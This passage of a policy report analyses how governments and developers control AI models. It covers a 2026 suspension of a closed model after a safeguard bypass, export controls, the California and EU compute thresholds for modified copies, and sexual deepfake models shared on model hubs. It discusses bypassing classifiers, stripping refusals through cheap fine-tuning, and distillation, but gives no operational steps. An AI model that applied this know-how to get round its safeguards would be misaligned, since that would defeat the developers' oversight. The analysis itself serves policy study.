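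Anthropic disputes that the bypass was dangerous. It gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight series. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that at least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work also considered it defensive research. If they are right, the government removed the model for nearly three weeks, but the abilities described in the report remained available in other models.

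### Export law instead of a safety test

The order didn't enforce a release-time rule. Anthropic had not failed a required test, and before the launch the US government, AISI and others had helped it spend thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

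It isn't clear that either ground covers a chatbot. Export rules were designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item, such as a file, and Hoefer points out that a model which answers prompts from anywhere fits them awkwardly. Fable 5's customers receive text but never the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog cites a 2016 rule suggesting that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and notes that regulators had classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

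The procedure was unusual too. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that the government published nothing about the order in the Federal Register, its official journal. Anthropic complied at once, so no court had to decide whether the order was lawful. The case is good evidence that a company can withdraw a closed model within hours, but weaker evidence that a government has a dependable legal power to force a withdrawal. Legislators who want that power would have to write it into a statute, with conditions for its use.

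### What a closed developer can do after release

Anthropic's withdrawal included the copies available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. An open-weight developer given the same order could delete its own download page, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it and could upload it elsewhere.

Suspending a model is the crudest control a closed developer has. Anthropic also changed the safeguards while the model was offline. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses, and says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The drawback is that Fable 5 now rejects more harmless requests from programmers. An open-weight developer can also publish an improved version, but anyone who prefers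 the old one can keep using it.

The developer of a closed model can also monitor it for misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It doubts that anyone can build a model that resists all such attempts, so it sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past them then usually gains nothing dangerous, and Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch more serious cases. This approach works only if requests pass through the developer's or a partner's servers.

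The developer can also choose its customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A developer that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can inspect the customer's training data, refuse the job, test the resulting model and delete it.

A test before release is more useful when the developer has these controls. The testers of Fable 5 missed the Amazon technique, or at least did not block it, and someone outside the company found it within three days. That gap would have been permanent in an open-weight model.

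### Ways around these controls

Fine-tuning services can weaken a closed model's safeguards too. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses all its controls, and the thief can retrain the model as cheaply as if the developer had published the weights. Hoefer mentions reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the claim came from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

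A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without the weights by training its own model on that model's answers. This is called distillation, and DeepSeek used it to improve smaller models with reasoning examples generated during R1's development. In a July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. A closed developer can try to detect and block accounts that collect answers in bulk, so it has some influence over how long its lead lasts.

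The lead is short in any case, and all the estimates below are under a year. AISI's estimate for hacking is four to seven months, which Hedlin (2026) uses in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* to show that the gap is narrowing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in May 2026. In July it judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a lag of four months since January 2026. These estimates cover different tests and models, so the differences between them may not mean much.

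R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks supporters of restrictions whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. For the flaws in the Amazon report, the restriction seems to have controlled only who could use the capability easily. But it probably did control Mythos 5's full hacking ability, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model's, for a while.

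Using the controls too readily could also drive customers to open-weight models. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if their government could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Chinese models, most of which people can download, already process about 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. If more users moved to open weights because they feared a shutdown, the share of expected harm from altered copies (*s*) could rise. No source shows that the June suspension had this effect.

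### What a few months are worth

Suppose a government regulated only closed models and did it perfectly, so that nobody could misuse them. People could still misuse an open-weight model once one reached the same ability. The rule would buy defenders some time, and how much good that did would depend on how quickly they could prepare. Let *L* be the lag in months before an equally capable open-weight model appears, and let *T* be the number of months that defenders need, both counted from the day they first get to use the closed model. Then:

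months of exposure = *T* − *L*, or zero if *L* is at least as long as *T*

The table uses invented values of *T* with AISI's range for *L*.

| What defenders have to do | *T* | Exposure with a lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix flaws in software that updates itself | 3 months | None |
| Replace old equipment that nobody can easily update | 24 months | 17 to 20 months |
| Prepare for an engineered virus | 60 months | 53 to 56 months |

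A few months may be enough for a company that can fix its own software and send the fix to every customer, but a hospital with ten-year-old machines gains much less. The benefit can recur as long as closed models stay ahead, because programmers can use each new one to check their code before attackers have an open-weight model that finds the same flaws.

In biology, the time gained is short compared with the time needed to prepare a defence. Amodei expects that capable models may be able to help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He compares the defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter, but it would have to be several times longer to leave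 enough time for a defence.

The lead time is wasted if defenders can't use the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version of a model of this class less than three months after limiting access to a handful of organisations. The safeguards on the public version were meant to preserve some of the defenders' advantage. The June order then cut off defenders too, because Anthropic had to disable Mythos 5 along with Fable 5. They lost two weeks, or more than a tenth of a four-month lead, although Anthropic's older models remained available. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back the cyber capabilities of US allies.

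Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for rating how serious a bypass is, and one criterion uses the same comparison with open-weight models. A bypass scores low on "capability gain" if a weaker, widely available model can already do what the bypass unlocks. The same bypass of Fable 5 would therefore score lower as open-weight models caught up. This is a sensible way to decide which bypass to fix first. It also means that a closed model's safeguards against any particular ability lose most of their value within months, and the developer has to rely on its next model being ahead again.

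### Export controls and published weights

The June order worked because Anthropic still had the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work once weights are public, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Other writers and governments have considered several possible chokepoints.

Governments can control a model most effectively before publication, when the developer has the only copy. Yet the US rule of January 2025 on advanced models exempted weights that a developer made public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave other countries a reason to favour open models, since publishing the weights removed the control. Former US official Chris McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration is not enforcing the earlier controls on models. China may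 move in the other direction. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* describes a surprise Chinese proposal for export controls that could restrict the country's open models. Beijing could use such a rule to stop the next release, but it couldn't recall models people already have.

Governments could also restrict access to computing power. Amodei, who wants mandatory testing for capable models, both open and closed, also favours keeping advanced chips out of China, partly because this would make it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law. But Chinese companies can rent chips as well as buy them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a US bill that would let the government require cloud companies to verify that their customers are either unrestricted or licensed. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* emphasises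 cloud services, identity systems and monitoring over restrictions on chips.

Control over cloud services would affect large models most. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so most people would have to rent a server to run it. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. This is the most common model size among the altered copies that Sokhansanj counted. Identity checks would also do little to prevent modification. Retraining a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* takes one chip and less than a day, and a customer renting that much would pass the check if they weren't on any list.

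US officials have also considered measures against the models themselves. Lawfare reports proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". Such measures could considerably reduce ordinary business use, because large American companies would probably obey them, but a criminal who already has the weights would have no reason to comply.

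Export controls are therefore more likely to delay the next capable open-weight model than to limit what people do with the current one. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general "may buy time" but can't determine which country leads in AI when developers everywhere share and adapt open weights. A delay in the next release would increase *L* for every defender, including those who never use a closed model.

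## California and EU thresholds that count modified models

Export controls act on a model before its weights spread or on the companies that host it. Legislators can also cover modified models directly, by setting how much further training makes a copy a new model and who is responsible for copies trained less than that. A California bill, a later California law and the EU's guidelines each do this differently. None of them puts a duty on someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals.

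### SB 1047 and the original developer's responsibility

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one, with all of a developer's duties, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

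Below that level, a modified copy was a "covered model derivative" and the original developer remained responsible for it. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model or its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer's safety protocol also had to describe how its tests dealt with later modification, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

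Premise 1 of the objection, that the duty attaches to one set of weights, is therefore false for SB 1047. A developer would have had to consider the models that other people could make from its weights, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The bill gave no figure for how much money or skill the developer should assume those people had.

Some duties, including the duty to be able to shut a model down, covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. An open-weight developer would not have broken the law by failing to recall copies that other people had downloaded, but it would have had to show that it took reasonable care before publishing the model.

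The bill would also have prevented developers from using a contract or licence to pass their liability to the people who used their models. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, which would have helped with the subsidiaries that Williams and colleagues warned about.

The definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The original developer would then be responsible for unmodified copies and very expensive modifications, but not for a $200 modification. Legislators can hardly have intended this, since they told developers to test for the removal of safeguards, but a court might have had to decide what the definition meant.

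### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main reason, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

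Newsom did not mention modified copies when he vetoed the bill, so he took no position on whether developers should be answerable for them. But his point about small models applies to most of the altered copies that researchers have counted, because training the original models typically took less than 1 percent of the bill's compute threshold.

Newsom preferred rules based on how people use AI, which are harder to apply to open weights. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that this would let companies develop systems unsafely and then tell people what not to do with them, with no way to enforce the restriction. Enforcement is largely impossible against someone running a model at home, but more feasible against a business with a website and paying customers, because a regulator can find it.

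### The EU's one-third test

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

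By the usual rule of thumb, the test is really about the amount of data:

modification FLOP ÷ original FLOP ≈ modification tokens ÷ original tokens

Someone modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on about 5 trillion more. The rule of thumb is less accurate for reinforcement learning, which also uses compute to generate the answers the model learns from.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, since training on the same data takes more compute when a model has more weights. It describes the threshold as high and says most fine-tuning will stay below it. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and calls it primarily forward-looking.

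A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, including testing. A third of the compute used to train an 8-billion-weight model costs under $400,000 at the price DeepSeek reported for V3's main training run, about $1.6 million per 10^24 FLOP. A company that spent this much modifying such a model would have to document the change but would not have to test the result for danger, unless the Commission designated the model individually.

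The threshold can also be much lower when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. If a modifier can't know or estimate that figure, and the original model carries systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold would be 6.7 × 10^25 if the figure were known, or 20 times higher. Two companies could therefore make the same modification to equally large models, and one could become a provider only because its model's developer had published less.

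None of this applies to the original developer's further training. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that this training is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. Under this approach, R1 would be a continuation of V3, and DeepSeek could not treat it as a separate model to avoid counting the compute twice. A provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it throughout that lifecycle, including after release.

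### What the EU expects of the original provider

One reason the guidelines give for the one-third test is that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a heavy modification will change the systemic risk. This seems to imply that it should foresee the effects of lighter ones. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more explicit. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign it commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under hostile pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they release the model.

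If the Commission takes this commitment seriously, it could matter more for cheap modification than the one-third test. A developer that relied on trained refusals to make a dangerous open-weight model acceptable would struggle to explain how it met the standard. The developer could instead show that the model isn't dangerous without its refusals, or that restoring knowledge the model lacks is expensive. But the Code doesn't specify an attacker's budget, so "robust enough" could mean resistance to $100 of retraining or to $1 million.

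The Code is also voluntary, and a developer may show by other means that it complies with the Act. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but it gained the power to fine providers only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it applies either document. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

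### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after the veto. The law again defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. A company that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the original training and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold.

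A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law doesn't define a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

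A modifier will rarely have to produce such a report, because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a frontier model. On the most natural reading, the compute someone else used to train the base model doesn't count toward the modifier's total. On that reading, a company that adds a little training to a frontier model isn't a frontier developer, even though the modified model is still a frontier model.

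This creates a gap even for expensive models. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25. If both stages count towards the total, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be its frontier developer. SB 1047 would also have left a gap here, because the original model was below 10^26 FLOP and the bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered.

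SB 53 requires much less of original developers as well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and notes that it sets no particular standard for the disclosures. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require developers to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. Amendments dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold. Newsom's earlier objection about smaller models could therefore be made against the law he signed. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that such models may pose catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

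Original developers still have some reason to consider modification, because the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify, and defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable harm from deployment. A large developer that publishes weights should therefore consider altered copies in its risk assessment. The law requires the developer to describe its approach and follow its own framework, which is a weaker requirement than a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

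### One base model and three modifiers

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold in all three texts. That much computing costs about $320 million at DeepSeek's price for V3. Three other organisations then modify the model. One removes its refusals using 10^20 FLOP, another specialises it in one scientific field using 10^23, and the third retrains it heavily using 8 × 10^25. The table assumes that SB 1047 had become law and that a court read its definition of derivatives broadly.

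| Modification | Share of original compute | Computing cost | SB 1047 | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 0.00005 percent | About $160 | Original developer answerable; modifier owes nothing | Modifier owes nothing | Modifier owes nothing |
| Specialised in one field | 0.05 percent | About $160,000 | Original developer answerable; modifier owes nothing | Modifier owes nothing | Modifier owes nothing |
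| Retrained heavily | 40 percent | About $130 million | Modifier becomes developer of a new covered model | Modifier becomes provider of a model with systemic risk | Modifier owes nothing |

The modifier who retrains the model heavily exceeds SB 1047's compute and cost limits and uses more than a third of the original compute. SB 53 does not cover this modifier because its own 8 × 10^25 FLOP is below 10^26, although the model's total is now 2.8 × 10^26. The modifier would be a frontier developer if it had used that total on a model of its own. If the original developer had done the same retraining, it would almost certainly owe a new transparency report.

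Someone who removes a model's refusals takes on no duty anywhere by doing so. Only SB 1047 would have made the original developer clearly responsible by statute for the altered copy. EU rules come close through the provider's continuing duty to assess risk and, for companies that signed it, the Code of Practice.

Several modifiers working in turn could also avoid the thresholds. If four unrelated companies each added 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to the same model, together they would use half as much compute as the original training. Each would stay below SB 1047's limit and below a third of the original compute, and none would have used enough to be a frontier developer under SB 53. This is probably a minor problem for now, because people seldom download models that others have modified several times.

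### The case for high thresholds

Supporters can reply that nobody designed these thresholds to catch a $160 change. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, stressed that, apart from a few whistleblower protections and rules for operators of large computer clusters, the bill would not apply to people who neither trained a model with $100 million of compute nor spent $10 million fine-tuning one. A company that spends $130 million retraining a model is in much the same position as an original developer, because it can afford testing, knows its training data and can decide whether to publish the result. It makes sense to treat that company as a developer and a hobbyist as a user.

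Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because compute measures how much training someone did, not what they trained the model to do. Any threshold low enough to catch the most worrying changes would also catch many harmless ones. To catch the removal of refusals in this example, legislators would have to set it at one two-millionth of the original compute. A group adapting the model to a minority language would need far more than that, and so would many companies teaching a model to answer questions about their products.

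The defence therefore holds for refusals, provided the original developer must plan for their removal, as SB 1047 would have required. Without that duty, a high threshold for modifiers leaves nobody responsible, which is roughly the position under SB 53.

The defence is less convincing for modifications that add ability, which can also be cheap, as R1 showed. The specialised model in the example used 0.05 percent of the original compute, about the same share as the full retraining run in *Deep Ignorance*. That may be enough to restore filtered knowledge. A company that did this with a biology model might create a new danger that the original developer hadn't tested for, while using far less than a third of the original compute.

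### Duties triggered by tested capability

Legislators could instead attach duties to a derivative if tests show that it has dangerous capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to make it. An early draft of SB 1047 took a similar approach to original models. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the draft's definition of "hazardous capability", which included abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning. That definition was probably too broad without a limit on the fine-tuning budget developers should assume, since someone with enough money and data can teach almost any large model almost anything.

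Among modified models, a capability trigger would be most useful for those like the specialised biology model. It would add little for a model whose refusals were removed if the original developer had already tested it without them. Heavy retraining would usually trigger duties under either kind of rule.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The criteria it must consider are also useful for comparing compute thresholds with capability triggers: whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold gives advance notice, since a modifier can estimate its FLOP before starting. But it is hard for outsiders to verify when the weights are public, because anyone can download and test a derivative, but the file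 doesn't show how much compute its maker used. Outsiders can check a capability trigger by testing the model, but the modifier learns the result only after paying for the training.

The cost of testing is the main drawback. Someone who spent $160,000 on a specialised model can't afford the kind of study OpenAI did on gpt-oss, and small research groups have even less money. Legislators could limit the burden by requiring tests only when a modifier adds substantial training in a listed field, such as virology or hacking, and by having a public body supply a standard test. The modifier would still need a way to get reliable results without publishing dangerous questions. Williams and colleagues propose a trigger for people who knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards. It would be cheaper because it depends on what the modifier did and knew, and it would also cover the removal of refusals.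 Neither trigger would reach an anonymous modifier whom regulators can't find.

The Commission's power to designate individual models is already a kind of capability trigger. The Commission says it will not accept safeguards as a reason to classify a highly capable model as free of systemic risk, which is sensible for open weights. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects in its guidelines that this level will rise over time. A derivative that could help with a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, even though its general abilities might then be unremarkable compared with newer models. A trigger for dangerous derivatives would work better with a fixed capability level for each kind of harm.

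### Effects on the decision to publish weights

Making developers answerable for other people's modifications could also discourage them from publishing weights. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a related choice as a game between a developer and a company that fine-tunes its model. The developer chooses how open to make the model. A regulator sets a standard of openness, which doesn't depend on training compute, and a developer whose model falls below it pays a compliance cost. The EU similarly exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements.

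In the game, the developer is indifferent between keeping the model closed and opening it to the required level when:

*p* = *θ* × [*α*₀ + (*δ* − *ε* − *c*) × *α*₁]

Here *α*₀ is the model's performance at release, *α*₁ is its performance after fine-tuning, *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, *ε* is the benefit to the developer's reputation from openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model. If *p* is below this value, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the compliance cost. Better models bring in more revenue when closed, so the exemption has to be worth more for their developers to open them.

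The game doesn't include responsibility for derivatives, but a simple extension shows its likely effect. If this responsibility adds a cost *k* that rises with openness, because more people can modify the model, then *k* goes inside the square brackets. With *θ* = 0.5, *α*₀ = *α*₁ = 1, *δ* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.15 and *c* = 0.01, the developer opens the model if *p* is at least 0.67 without the added cost, or at least 0.77 when *k* is 0.2. The exemption must therefore be worth about 15 percent more. These values are illustrative, and the calculation treats performance after fine-tuning as fixed.

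For models with systemic risk, the EU offers no such exemption to offset this burden, and developers who signed the Code of Practice must also consider fine-tuning attacks. Some developers may respond by keeping their models closed. That is the intended result if a model would be dangerous without its refusals. But researchers and small companies would lose out if a harmless model stayed closed, which could happen if its developer was unsure how a court would interpret "reasonable care."

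Qiu and colleagues find that a developer may choose not to release a model in any form when the compliance cost and the openness standard are both very high. They also find that moderate rules sometimes leave both companies better off, mainly when the original model is weak and gains a lot from fine-tuning. They acknowledge that their game generally treats openness as beneficial and leaves out safety risks, so it can't show whether fewer open models would be better or worse overall. It does suggest that a rule on derivatives should state in advance which tests a developer must run and what attacker it must assume, so that a developer with a harmless model could calculate what publication would cost.

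## Deepfake image models: duties on modifiers, hosts, app operators and users

Compute thresholds miss cheap modifications, so legislators may prefer to put duties on the people who make a harmful copy, store it, build a product on it or use it. A deepfake is a synthetic image or video of a real, identifiable person that looks authentic. Sexual deepfakes are a good test of such duties because they are common, people often make them with altered open-weight models, and governments have adopted or proposed rules for almost everyone involved.

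### Almost 35,000 models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, for variants their makers had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths were small add-on files that only work with a base model. The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They classed 2,083 as deepfake models, and 96 percent of those depicted women.

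Many makers said they had used as few as 20 images of the person, and one online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that a consumer computer is enough. Some of this evidence comes from people who promote such models, but the number of uploads makes it believable. Almost 2,400 new variants appeared on Civitai in December 2024 alone. Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

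Not all of the 34,439 variants are tools for making sexual images. About 15 percent were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag. These figures probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to be discreet. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images to check.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 sexual AI images and videos of real people in posts collected over 41 days in early 2026 from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. About 56 percent depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5 percent in earlier research. Part of that difference probably comes from the choice of site, since a marketplace studied earlier allowed only celebrities as targets. The software that sorted celebrities from other people was also wrong in 12 of 100 test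 images. But the technology has made ordinary people easier to target, because a single photograph can now be enough.

### Original developers and training data

Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models, released in August 2022, on web images that included pornography, and supplied a separate filter that users could switch off. It removed adult images from the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Users complained, and the company appears to have resumed training on adult images for SDXL, released in July 2023.

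In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the variants of each version on Civitai that were tagged for sexual content. The last column follows from the ratio they give of sexual variants to others.

| Version | Adult images in training data | Sexual variants | Ratio of sexual to other variants | Other variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
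| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | About 900 |
| SDXL | Apparently included | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

The filtered version had 200 times fewer sexual variants than the first. It also had about 80 times fewer variants of other kinds, so most of the difference arose because people hardly adapted it for anything. The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it could not produce sexual content, and another also found it poor at celebrities and artists. The ratio of sexual to other variants fell from 0.49 to 0.20, which is a more cautious measure of the filter's effect on sexual use among people who did adapt the model.

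Stability AI could not make anyone switch to the filtered version 2.0. More than two years after its release, when Hawkins and colleagues wrote their study, people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. A duty to filter would have worked much better if it had applied before the first release. The first version had also learned from pornography before anyone outside the company changed it, so modification was not the original problem.

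Filtering doesn't always have this effect. Alibaba says it filtered the training data for its open-weight video model Wan, yet Cui and colleagues traced 66.5 percent of the videos in their collection to Wan. Alibaba described the filter in one sentence, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it was. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and found no mention of testing for sexual content after fine-tuning.

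Under an Arkansas law of April 2025, the state's attorney general can sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards". A developer that had removed adult images from its training data would presumably have a better defence than one that supplied a filter users could switch off. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court expected the safeguards to survive modification.

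### Modifiers

Williams and colleagues note that the UK's Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence depends on the model's purpose, so someone who modifies a model in 15 minutes on a home computer is as liable as a company that spends millions doing so.

A purpose test is workable here because a model optimised for child abuse images has no ordinary legitimate use. The test is harder to apply to models of adults because people could use the same model of a politician for satire or for sexual images, and a ban on making it would cover both. Legislators could require proof of sexual intent, but makers would then have more reason to leave the purpose out of the model's description.

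People try to share models of the kind the UK offence covers. Civitai said in a progress report, cited by Hawkins and colleagues, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload them and was removing roughly five to ten a month. Police can sometimes find the people involved in this abuse. In early 2025 they made dozens of arrests in connection with an international group that shared AI-generated child abuse material, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

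For adult deepfakes, a few prosecutions could affect a fair share of the supply. The celebrity models on Civitai came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975. But about half of the accounts uploaded only one model, and someone who makes a model for private use doesn't need an account.

Fear of the law may also change how people share models without stopping the sharing. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who said that one skilled maker shared models only by peer-to-peer file transfer because he was American. The claim is hearsay about one person, but such behaviour would be a plausible response to legal risk. Showing that the UK offence deters modifiers would require evidence of prosecutions or of a fall in the number of such models, and none of these studies measures either.

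### Civitai's ban and where the models went

Before 2025, Civitai's rules for real people covered the images on display but not what a model could produce, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample pictures. Enforcement was also uneven. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 paid requests users posted on the site and found 323 for deepfakes of real people. In 24 of those, Civitai itself had rated a sample image as mature.

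Payment firms applied the decisive pressure. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai would have to stop taking card payments on 23 May 2025. That month, Civitai announced that it would ban all models designed to depict real people. The company also cited new regulations in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). A second site, Tensor.Art, restricted celebrity and pornographic models under similar pressure and described the step as temporary (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

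Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, more than Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier. Users had already begun to save copies. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they uploaded over 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under generic names. That is about a tenth of the models deleted, though the reporter could find only copies that matched a list of deleted models. Kamachee and colleagues say Hugging Face left some of them up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

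Other copies went to less visible places. *It Takes a Forum* found that 4chan users shared more models and related files in July and August 2025, possibly in response to the ban. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues followed links from 4chan to an archive of models that other sites had removed. The original host had deleted 63 percent of the linked models at least once, but people could still download them.

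None of these studies measured whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban. Kamachee and colleagues argue that making models harder to find reduces harm even if determined users can still get them. They compare this approach to online piracy, where one study found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. They expect a similar effect on deepfakes because many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill.

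That argument is reasonable for people who make the images themselves. On the 4chan board, however, many users post a photograph and ask someone else to make the image. A small, experienced group fulfils these requests, and its members are the most able to find an archived model. A host's ban would therefore reduce this kind of abuse only if it also discouraged these experienced users.

A host's rules still seem to affect what people upload. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues examined before the ban, deepfakes made up 18 percent of variants on Civitai and 4 percent on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's policy as prohibiting depictions without consent, although 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people. The two sites also attract different users, so their policies may explain only part of the difference.

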